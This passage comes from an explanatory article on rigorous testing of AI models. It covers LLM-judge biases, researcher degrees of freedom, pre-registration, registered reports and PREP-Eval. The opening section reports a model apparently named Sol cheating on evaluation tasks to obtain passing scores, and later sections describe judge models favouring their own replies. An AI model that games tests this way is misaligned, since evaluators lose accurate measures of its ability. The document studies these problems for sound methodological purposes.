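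| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to obtain a passing score rather than its ability to program.

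METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Readers still have a reason to start with 11.3 hours, the figure from METR's usual rule, because METR did not choose that rule to suit Sol. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could apply the same rule with different wording and get a different figure.

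### Using a model as the judge

Two people could each score all 600 crossword explanations in about ten hours, at a minute per explanation. Larger studies often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. A model judge is fast and cheap, but it has its own biases, and the protocol has to specify its exact version and prompt.

When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect the verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 500 pairs of replies in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict both times for 87.4% of pairs, Google's Gemma 4 for 83.7% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for 80.0%. A tester can run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

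Yin and colleagues also added invented citations and academic jargon to wrong answers. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 51.0% of the time, close to guessing. Adding a warning about this bias to the judge's prompt raised the figures to 90.6% and 74.8%.

Judges may also favour their own writing. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of replies that two other models had rated as equally good. They measured how often each judge chose its own reply in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline of how often it chose a given reply when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.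 Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no bias.

These results depend on the two rating models correctly judging which replies were equally good, and their scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.66. The comparisons also came from just 100 questions, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. This is the same precaution as treating the conversation as the unit of analysis, and the large effects remained.

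Some apparent self-preference is really uncertainty. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the votes changed. Only about half of the earlier results they re-examined remained statistically significant. Most of their judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so this share may not hold for current models.

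*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they did badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that such reasoning helps. A judge is safer if it can do the task and comes from a different company. It also shouldn't see who wrote a reply, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the author can bias verdicts in either direction. In the crossword test, one model writes every reply, so a general liking for its style would not favour one condition over another.

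### When the judge changes version

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change the scores even if the replies stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to older and newer versions of three models. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma appeared stricter on constructed examples, but the difference was unclear on ordinary proposals. The newer Mistral-Small gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the older version's top 30%. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only the explanations would not have noticed the fault.

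Commercial models also shift between versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays. All five version changes in the study made the marking harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable partway through. Sunkavalli worked alone and used a single cloud platform, whose software could account for part of the shifts. Whatever the cause, if the woman scored her full-history replies in September and the fresh ones in November, a change in the judge could look like an effect of the history. She should score all the replies together, in random order, with one snapshot of the judge.

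Sunkavalli found that averaging several scores from one judge made them more stable but no more accurate, because the average keeps the judge's systematic error. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, similarly found that repeated samples from a judge added little when their errors were correlated.

### Checking a model judge against people

Agreement between several model judges is also weak evidence, because they can share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with reply length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same replies did not. A panel of model judges could therefore confirm a chatbot's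 description of itself that human ratings would not support.

To check an automated judge, two people score a random sample of replies from every condition without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, it may be good enough to score the rest. Baltes and colleagues note that studies in related fields commonly use 100 comparisons, though often without justifying the number.

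The tester should also check the judge's errors separately for each condition. Suppose 40% of the explanations are good in both conditions, and the judge passes all of them. If it also passes 10% of the bad explanations from fresh chats and 25% of the longer, more confident bad ones from the full history, it will report pass rates of 46% and 55%. The nine-point advantage would come entirely from the judge's errors, although its overall agreement with people would still look good. A human-scored sample of 25 replies per condition would be too small to detect this difference in errors reliably, so a study that depends on the judge should have people score more replies.

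The human-scored replies are worth keeping as an anchor set, a fixed collection for testing later versions of the judge. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove, and that rescoring just 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 scores. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, testers should not use it. If it ranks the items differently, they need to score the old replies again. If it is only harsher or more lenient, they can adjust the scale. Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the check then gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

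### What would count against the claim

A result may miss statistical significance only because the test was too small, so the confidence interval for the difference is more informative. With 150 clues per condition, the interval extends about 11 percentage points either way.

If the full history solves 46% of the clues and the fresh chat 45%, the interval runs from about −10 to +12 points. That excludes a gain of 20 points, so it counts against the claim. If the full history solves 55% and the fresh chat 45%, the interval runs from about −1 to +21 points. That is compatible with both no gain and the full 20 points, so the result is inconclusive and only a larger test could settle it. Zhang and Yang treat their own null results this way, stating how large an effect the data exclude.

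The woman would register the following protocol before the first run.

| Item | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this six-month history, the model solves at least 20 percentage points more new cryptic clues than in a fresh chat, and neither a summary nor an unrelated history gives the same benefit |
| System | One named snapshot through the API; web search and other tools off; all settings recorded |
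| Test items | 150 unpublished clues from one setter, none of which appears in the history |
| Prompt | One fixed message, printed in full; only the clue changes |
| Conditions | Full history; fresh chat with a factual summary; unrelated history of equal length; fresh chat alone |
| Published files | Both histories, with private details removed; the summary; the clues and solutions; the code; every reply |
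| Trials | One new conversation per clue in each condition, 600 in all, in random order over several days |
| Unit of analysis | The conversation, matched by clue |
| Main outcome | The single answer on the first line matches the setter's solution |
| Second outcome | The explanation passes a written rubric with borderline examples |
| Scorers | Software for answers; two people who don't know the condition for explanations; Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8 |
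| Model judge, if used | A fixed version and prompt, no author labels, and a check against human scores in every condition |
| Retries | Up to three, only when the API returns an error and no text |
| Refusals and unfinished replies | Failures in the main analysis; counted separately for each condition |
| Analysis | McNemar's test at the two-sided 5% level for the full history against each other condition, with 95% confidence intervals |
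| Supports the claim | The full history does significantly better than all three other conditions, and its interval against the fresh chat includes gains of 20 points or more |
| Counts against the claim | The whole interval for the full history minus the fresh chat lies below 20 points |
| Counts against the need for a long conversation | The full history beats the fresh chat, but its whole interval against the summary or the unrelated history lies below 20 points |
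| Inconclusive | Any other result |

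## Pre-registration and the choices it is meant to fix

The crossword protocol fixes about twenty details, and the woman could have defended different choices for most of them. If she waits to fix them until she has seen some results, she can change them one at a time until the test supports her claim.

Suppose her six-month history makes no difference, but she tests it with 15 differently worded prompts, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive grows with each test, as it did for the twenty users who each ran one. For *k* independent tests it is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 54% for 15 prompts and 92% for 50. She could then publish the full text of the prompt that gave the strongest result and describe its analysis correctly, and readers would not know that she had tried 14 others.

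Tests of similar prompts are rarely independent. If she uses the same clues every time and they happen to suit the full history, most of the prompts will benefit together. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive, because 15 tests that nearly always agree amount to little more than one test. The table gives that chance for 15 two-sided tests, assuming normally distributed results.

| Correlation between the tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
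|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 54% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, trying 15 prompts nearly triples the error rate.

Readers who know how many tests were run can correct for the number. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 prompts a 5% threshold becomes 0.33%. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%, however correlated the tests are. But readers can't apply the correction if the report mentions only one prompt.

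### Thirty-one choices

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices of model, prompt, settings, scoring and analysis that a tester can vary until a result appears. Doing so, deliberately or not, is called p-hacking. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, in seven groups, for experiments with AI agents.

| Group | Choices | What the woman could do after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, sampling settings, reasoning budget, fine-tuned or base model | Report only the snapshot on which the full history won |
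| Software around the model | Memory, tools, position of instructions, number of agents, timing of requests | Move her instructions into the system prompt |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, length of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Cut the first two months from the history file |
| Design | Tasks, test items, number of replies | Drop a puzzle that she now considers unfair |
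| Handling of replies | Reading answers, refusals, validity rules, retries | Accept "SILENT or ENLIST" as correct |
| Analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of measures, exclusions | Switch from counting right answers to rating explanations |
| Reporting | Omitted results, predictions written afterwards, hidden pilots | Leave out the unrelated history |

With only two options for each of ten choices, the woman would have 1,024 versions of her experiment. She can go wrong even if she runs only one of them. If the full history does better on anagrams, she may decide that anagrams are the fairest test, although she would have chosen double meanings if those had gone better. She runs a single analysis and never feels that she is searching, but her choice of analysis depended on the results. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking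 paths.

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are especially vulnerable because they are both flexible and cheap. Psychologists also have many choices, but they must recruit and pay people for every new attempt. Developers can rerun a standard AI benchmark cheaply, but its questions and scoring rules are fixed. Someone who writes their own prompts for a chatbot has as many choices as a psychologist and can run each new attempt cheaply.

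### One question and 2,430 experiments

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a well-documented human bias in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. People who are first asked whether the Nile is longer than 10,000 km usually give a higher estimate of its length than people who are first asked whether it is longer than 1,000 km. Psychologists measure the effect with an anchoring index. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 0.5 means raising the number by 100 raised the typical estimate by 50. People typically have an index of 0.3 to 0.6.

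Vaccaro combined nine models from three families (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama) with three kinds of system prompt: one gave the model a human-like persona, one offered an incentive, and one left the prompt out. She also varied how far the anchor lay from the answer (three levels), how the prompt introduced it (three ways), the question (five) and whether the analysis excluded outliers (yes or no). This produced

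9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

specifications, where a specification is one complete set of choices.

The anchoring indices ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, well beyond the human range. A researcher could therefore pick specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could also report that three models from different families all showed a human-like bias. Readers would take this for a robustness check, although the researcher had picked the three from a much larger set.

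Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The range also doesn't measure how often researchers mislead themselves in practice. Some of the spread is presumably chance, and some probably reflects real differences in how the nine models respond to an anchor. A report that one model anchored on one question could therefore be true, but it would be a mistake to extend it to language models in general. Registering one specification in advance stops a researcher from picking the most striking of the 2,430, but it does not make the result apply to the other 2,429.

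### What Vaccaro asks researchers to register

Vaccaro's remedy is a registration form designed for these experiments. Like the crossword protocol, it fixes the model snapshot, the settings, the full prompts, the retries and the treatment of refused or unreadable replies. For a model with public weights, researchers also record the hash of the weights file and any quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory). If the model can look things up, they describe the documents it searches and the search method.

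Researchers also describe their pilot tests, which the crossword protocol omits. They report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. The woman might write that she tried four wordings on 30 practice clues and kept the one that produced the fewest unreadable replies, which would be harmless. If she kept the one that gave the full history its biggest lead, readers would have reason to wonder whether other wordings would show any lead at all.

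For each confirmatory analysis, researchers name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect. If model judges do the scoring, researchers also decide how to handle disagreements and refusals. They label all other analyses exploratory. Instead of a significance test, researchers can register an estimate with a confidence interval, or a prediction and the measure they will use to score it.

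Some decisions sensibly depend on early results, and Vaccaro allows for this with staged registration. In her example, researchers commit to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and to using harder questions from a reserve set if it exceeds 90%. The woman might need the second rule, which she has to write before she runs the pilot. If a fresh chat already solved 95% of the practice clues, her history could not add 20 percentage points, so she would ask the setter for harder clues.

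Finally, researchers say where they will publish the raw outputs, data and code, and confirm that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that this statement guarantees nothing, but a researcher who signs it falsely has more to lose than one who was merely vague. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before any results exist and, if it approves the plan, agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the researchers find. This prevents the journal from rejecting the study because its result is dull, which can still happen after ordinary registration. Reviewers can also point out flaws while there is still time to fix them.

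Wiseman and Watt (2026) point out in *Study preregistration* that parapsychologists used a prototype of the format long before mainstream psychology did. The psychologist Chris Chambers introduced the modern version in 2013, and more than 350 journals had adopted it by 2024, according to Hilda Bastian's account of a workshop at the Royal Society in London, *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (PLOS Blogs).

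Slow review is a particular problem for tests of commercial models. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of psychology papers and found that ordinary review took an average of about 260 days from submission to acceptance. ChatGPT users had 30 days' notice of GPT-4.5's removal, so a tester could lose access to a model while reviewers were still discussing the plan. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which a group of academics launched in 2021, tries to speed up review by letting researchers book reviewers before the plan is finished. About three dozen journals have agreed to offer acceptance in principle to plans that pass its review.

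The format has other drawbacks. A researcher who gets a spectacular result may regret having promised it to a less prestigious journal, and if a journal rejects a plan, the researcher may never run the study.

### Specification curves

Even an honest, well-reviewed plan may happen to use a specification that gives an unusual answer. A specification curve deals with this by covering many specifications. The researcher lists reasonable ones, runs them all and plots the results from lowest to highest, usually with marks underneath that identify the choices behind each.

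The woman could combine three wordings of her prompt, two snapshots and two rules for unfinished replies, for 12 specifications. She can apply both rules to the same replies, so she would need 3,600 conversations, six times her original 600. If the full history scored 15 to 25 points higher than the fresh chat in all 12, she could rule out the wording as the explanation. If it scored higher only when she excluded unfinished replies, readers would see that the scoring rule had produced the difference.

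The value of a specification curve depends on how the researcher chose the specifications. A tester who had already tried 50 wordings could include only the favourable ones. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register the whole set in advance, along with a rule for combining the results, such as a pooled average or the worst case, and to report every result. In her view, a study that promises to test three models and reports all three is much better evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked. Readers also shouldn't count 12 favourable results as 12 independent confirmations, since they all come from the same clues and some come from the same replies.

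### Cheap experiments and open code

Horton (2023) argued in the original version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that pre-registration was unlikely to work for economic experiments that use language models in place of people. He wrote that registries suit research in which each experiment has a substantial fixed cost, and he saw little benefit in one when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". He suggested "push button" reproducibility instead, so that anyone could copy the code, run it with their own account and check whether slightly different wording changed the result.

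As an example of this approach, the 2026 revision by Horton, Filippas and Manning had GPT-4 play people with different political views and judge whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. To check whether the pattern depended on one wording, they repeated the experiment in ten languages, in ten other settings (such as a bakery before a holiday), and with ten stories that GPT-4 had written to draw different answers. Each set produced 2,400 replies, and the code for all of the sets is public. The software comes from Expected Parrot, in which all three researchers have a financial interest.

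Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary. At Horton's price, trying 15 prompts takes less than eight minutes and costs $15, so little discourages a researcher from trying more until one works. She points to systematic reviews, which combine the findings of published studies. Reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing, and researchers widely endorse registries for these reviews because reviewers have so many choices about what to include.

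Vaccaro's reply succeeds for claims about chatbots, but Horton wanted to explore ideas about human behaviour with a model and then test the promising ones on people. If a cheap simulation gives a false lead, the later experiment should expose it. No human experiment follows a claim that a chatbot has developed a new ability, so the test on the chatbot must itself be confirmatory. Such tests are also not always cheap. Horton's four original experiments cost about $50 in total, but half of the 600 conversations in the crossword test begin with six months of messages. Those messages add to the cost because API providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes.

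Vaccaro is right that open code does not replace registration, though some machine-learning researchers argue that open code is enough because anyone can rerun the experiment. Rerunning it shows whether the final version produces the reported numbers, but not how many earlier versions the researcher abandoned. Reviewers with a deadline are also unlikely to search through the alternatives.

Pre-registration does not correct a flawed method. The three MIT students found the faulty retry loop in the exam preprint because they could read the grading code. If the researchers had registered that loop in advance, GPT-4's perfect score would have been just as misleading. Gelman (2017) made a similar point when he declined to join a registered test of extrasensory perception. He argued that registration still leaves a 5% chance of a false positive and cannot make up for poor measurement.

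### Exploring first and registering afterwards

A tester can try 15 prompts, pick the best performer and register it as if it were the first she tried. How much harm this does depends on the data she uses next. If none of the prompts has a real effect and she runs the registered test on new clues, the chosen prompt has only a 5% chance of passing, however many she tried before, because its earlier luck does not carry over to the new clues.

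If she reuses the old clues, some of the luck carries over, especially at temperature 0, where the model will mostly repeat its earlier answers. If she skips the new run and submits the replies she already has, the registration is worthless because the chance of a false positive is still 54%.

Even with new clues, readers may think that an effect is general when it is specific to one prompt. The winning prompt may have a real effect that the other 14 lack, and it will then rightly pass the registered test. Readers can learn about the other 14 from the pilot history.

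But the pilot history depends on honesty. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if they must also publish their raw outputs. Her reply is convincing for honest testers who are forgetful or too hopeful, but it does much less about those prepared to lie, because outsiders cannot see the trial runs on their accounts. A better safeguard is to make early exploration useless. The clue-setter could write the test clues only after the woman registers her plan, then give them to a third person who runs the test. Researchers can also register a test for a model that no one can use yet, which is the idea behind *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026).

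### Discovery and arbitrary choices

Many researchers worry that a fixed plan discourages discovery. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers in experimental economics. About two-thirds viewed registration favourably, and 86% had registered at least one study, but a sizeable share expected it to reduce creativity and the amount of research.

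The usual answer is that registration only requires researchers to label exploratory work as exploratory. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) describe a registration as "a plan, not a prison" and say they have often departed from their own plans and reported it. In that paper, they disclose that they added one sentence to a registered ChatGPT prompt.

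This answer works well for claims about chatbots, because most such claims begin with a surprise. The woman can publish what she noticed as an exploratory finding, then register a test of it. If the test confirms the finding, her original observation becomes more credible than if she had claimed to expect it all along.

The case for pre-registration is weaker for work that never reaches a fixed hypothesis. Miriah Meyer, one of the paper's contributors, argued that design research changes direction as it proceeds, and that registration could force the standards of hypothesis testing on it. A year-long study of how a chatbot's persona develops might have the same problem. A dated log of each decision would probably help readers more than a plan that soon goes out of date.

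Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. At the Royal Society workshop, Chris Donkin argued that choosing an analysis because it was announced beforehand is no less arbitrary than choosing it for its statistical significance. Bastian replies in PLOS Blogs that choosing by significance is not arbitrary, because it pushes published results in a known direction.

A researcher who blindly picks one of the 2,430 specifications behind Vaccaro's anchoring results could land anywhere in the range, while one who looks at the results first and hopes for a large effect will land near the top. The blind choice may not represent the other specifications, but the researcher did not choose it for its result. Vaccaro accepts that one specification cannot establish a general finding and recommends registering a set. This also reduces the risk of what the psychologist E.J.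 Wagenmakers, at the workshop, called "model myopia", in which researchers report only one statistical analysis when other reasonable ones would give different results.

### How closely psychologists followed their plans

A registered plan is useful only if researchers follow it or say where they did not. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked whether researchers had done so in the first articles to earn a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, published between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 registered plans. Claesen and colleagues excluded 11 plans before comparing the rest with the articles, four because readers could not clearly identify or find the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis or the sample size.

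They compared the remaining 27 studies with their plans on six points. Two had no deviations, one disclosed all of its deviations, and the other 24 had at least one that they did not fully disclose. The problems were most common in three parts of the plan.

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Some deviation not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis | 9 studies | 5 | 13 |
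| Rules for excluding data | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |

Some deviations were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake and disclosed it. Other deviations involved the choices that registration is supposed to fix. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those studies identified all such analyses as unplanned.

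Claesen and colleagues do not treat these deviations as evidence of p-hacking. When they sent their assessments to the original researchers, some replied that a reviewer had suggested the change, or that a detail had seemed too obvious to mention. Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 assessments in response, and eight disagreements remained. Their sample was small, came from one journal and dated from a time when pre-registration was new to psychologists. They cite a later review of 20 registered gambling studies that still found undisclosed deviations in 65%, although adherence had improved between 2017 and 2020.

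A detailed template may help. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 38 plans, but none of the seven that used a template. Seven plans are too few to prove much, and researchers who look for a template may be more careful anyway.

Someone also has to compare the paper with the plan. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins describes a paper whose researchers said they had registered all of their confirmatory analyses. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, read the registration and found no mention of the analysis behind the paper's title. The reviewers had apparently missed this. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, only 70% of respondents said they checked registrations at least some of the time when reviewing a paper. If the woman publishes her crossword results, she could make the check easier by putting the registered plan and a list of changes on the first page.

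### Whether registered studies report different results

Vaccaro's early evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and fewer positive results comes from three papers, but only two of them support her.

*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median effect of 0.16 in registered studies and 0.36 in unregistered ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary papers and found a large difference in the share of positive results. Van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports and matched each of 193 registered studies with an unregistered one on a similar topic from the same year. They found almost identical shares of positive results in the two groups.

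*Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychological traits and found that only 26 mentioned a registration, which is consistent with the first two papers.

| Comparison | Positive results with registration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz: registered reports and ordinary registration | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues: registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
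| van den Akker and colleagues: ordinary registration only | 69% | 68% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024*: studies with at least one significant association | 81% | 97% |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each paper, often the one the researchers most wanted to confirm, while van den Akker and colleagues counted results throughout the paper. Registered reports also remove the journal's reason to prefer a positive result, which ordinary registration does not. That may explain much of the gap between 44% and 69%.

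Van den Akker and colleagues' result on effect sizes is inconclusive. The average was 0.29 in registered studies and 0.36 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant but could still be real. Registered studies had much larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many participants they needed. Larger samples detect more real effects, which might have hidden a fall in false positives, but the researchers found no sign of this when they adjusted for sample size.

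None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of registration, because researchers chose whether to register. Those who did may, for example, be more junior or more concerned with responsible research practices, and matching studies by topic and year does not remove such differences.

The amount of detail in the plan may matter more than registering it. At the Royal Society workshop, Abel Brodeur presented an analysis in which he and his colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in randomised economics trials. Registered trials showed about as many signs as unregistered ones, but trials with a complete analysis plan seemed to show fewer. A researcher who registered only "I will test whether my chatbot solves more crosswords" would leave nearly all of Vaccaro's 31 choices open.

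## How pre-registration is used in AI evaluation research

AI researchers took up pre-registration later than researchers in medicine and psychology. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), and found only four that mentioned pre-registration. Two of the four shared registrations for their own studies.

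Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed different questions for different kinds of study. A team comparing two translation systems would register its data, settings and measures, much as a psychologist would. A team planning an error analysis, in which people sort a system's mistakes into types, would register the mistakes it expected, how it would choose the outputs to read and how many judges would read them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues hoped that these questions would discourage researchers from printing a few bad outputs beside cherry-picked good ones. They also acknowledged an objection specific to their field. NLP researchers have observed many effects that they cannot explain, so they may need better theories before registered tests of those effects are very useful.

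### Two early registered studies

In April 2023, a LessWrong user posted a plan to test whether GPT-3.5 gives more wrong answers when its earlier answers in the conversation were wrong. The questions were simple, such as whether apples are red or blue. The plan specified the model snapshot, the temperature, ten versions of the system prompt, and a range of 0 to 10 earlier wrong answers, with 100 trials for most combinations.

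One pre-registration left room for choice because it planned four significance tests for each of ten prompts, 40 in all, without stating how many had to be significant to support the hypothesis. If the effect did not exist, 40 tests at the 5% level would produce two false positives on average. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering which tests belong to a group and how the researcher will control errors across that group.

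Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *"Correct answers" from the psychology of artificial intelligence*, pre-registered a study on the Open Science Framework (OSF) based on Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 psychology studies with human volunteers. They ran 14 of the 28 on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. The other 14 did not suit a text model, for instance because they used pictures.

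The team could analyse only eight of the 14 studies as planned. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the eight, while the human volunteers had reproduced four. In each of the other six, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in almost every run to a question where the analysis needed varied answers. Asked about its politics, for example, it chose the most conservative option in 99.6% of 1,030 runs, so the team could not compare conservatives with liberals. When they reversed the order of the options, it chose a liberal option in 99.3% of runs.

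Park and colleagues had adapted an analysis plan written for people, who disagree with one another, and they admit they had not considered this outcome. A pilot of 20 runs per question would probably have revealed it. The registration was still useful because the public plan covered 14 studies, so the team could not quietly drop the six that failed.

### How common registration is now

There appears to be no count of how many AI evaluations are registered. In her 2026 paper, Vaccaro calls on conferences, journals and funders to make registration standard for experiments with AI agents, and describes the field's transparency norms as underdeveloped. This suggests that registration is still unusual. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found at least one registered study in about 43% of a sample of psychology papers. Checking a random sample of AI conference papers for registrations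 could give a comparable figure.

Evaluations by AI companies would be harder to count, because companies do not publish all of them. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents that the largest developers publish with new models. They found very little about why the developer had chosen the reported benchmarks, or whether it had run others and left them out. A company has a strong incentive to publish its best scores and to compare its model with rivals only where this is favourable.

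### PREP-Eval

In the same paper, Carro and colleagues propose a remedy called PREP-Eval (Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations), a guide to planning, registering and reporting an evaluation. The project's web page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, divides the work into six phases. The examples in the table are for an imaginary shop that wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot is ready to use.

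| Phase | What the team does | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the system under test, the criteria for success, the resources and the risks | Decide to launch only if the chatbot gives wrong refund advice in fewer than 2% of conversations |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compares possible methods, justifies one and specifies the analysis | Have two employees mark 1,000 test conversations, and report the error rate with a 95% confidence interval |
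| 3. Project plan | Sets a timetable, asks for comments and registers the plan in a time-stamped repository | Register the plan before the first test conversation |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, documents any changes, then collects and cleans the data | Add a marking rule after the employees disagree about partial refunds |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis, and checks its assumptions and any odd results | Find that most of the wrong advice concerns gift cards |
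| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions, reviews the process, decides what to do next and completes the registration with a final report | Postpone the launch, and explain the added marking rule |

Like many companies that evaluate a chatbot, the shop needs to estimate an error rate and make a decision, and it has no hypothesis to test. Registration is still useful because it fixes the standard for that decision in advance. Otherwise, a manager eager to launch might see a 3% error rate and decide that anything under 5% had always been acceptable.

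One of PREP-Eval's worked examples is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A red team has no hypothesis to confirm, since it expects to find failures, but it can register how it will write its prompts and how many it will try. The number of attempts matters because ten false statements in 200 attempts are much more worrying than ten in 20,000. Carro and colleagues add that planning exposes practical problems while they are still easy to fix, and that a record of what went wrong helps other teams.

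PREP-Eval is less strict than Vaccaro's form because it lets a team adjust its plan after the pilots and again after a first look at the full data. The shop could notice the gift-card problem and analyse those conversations separately, which is sensible. But a team testing a hypothesis would be changing choices that registration was meant to fix in advance, and would have to label the new analysis exploratory. For a confirmatory test, it is safer to explore only the pilot data and leave the main data unopened until the analysis plan is final.

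### Registering a test for the next model

Most registration forms ask researchers to confirm that they have not yet collected any data. This is easy to believe when a psychologist has not yet recruited volunteers, but harder to believe when the subject is a commercial chat model. A model already on sale can answer thousands of questions in an hour, so a tester could run the whole experiment and then register it later the same day.

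*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, proposes avoiding p-hacking by running the analysis on a model released after registration. Researchers use current models to choose their prompts, settings and analysis, then register these with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the analysis on the first eligible model to come out.

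A pre-registered rule for choosing models must be clear enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Researchers might name the model families, set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and state what happens if a company launches a new family. They should also specify when to replace a model that gives too many unusable answers with the next one.

Thomas and colleagues focused mainly on studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. For example, a nutrition researcher might use a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment, and keep rewording the prompt until the output showed a reduction. To find out how often this would work on the next model, the team chose two tasks where they knew there was no effect.

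| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Did a person or an AI write this review? | On which of two consecutive days did this person consume fewer calories? |
| Items | 100 reviews from 2020 | 100 pairs of days |
| True answer | None by AI, assuming that reviewers had no such tools in 2020 | The second day in about half of pairs (49 of these 100) |
| What counts as a hack | At least 3% of valid answers are "AI" | At least 53% of valid answers are the second day |

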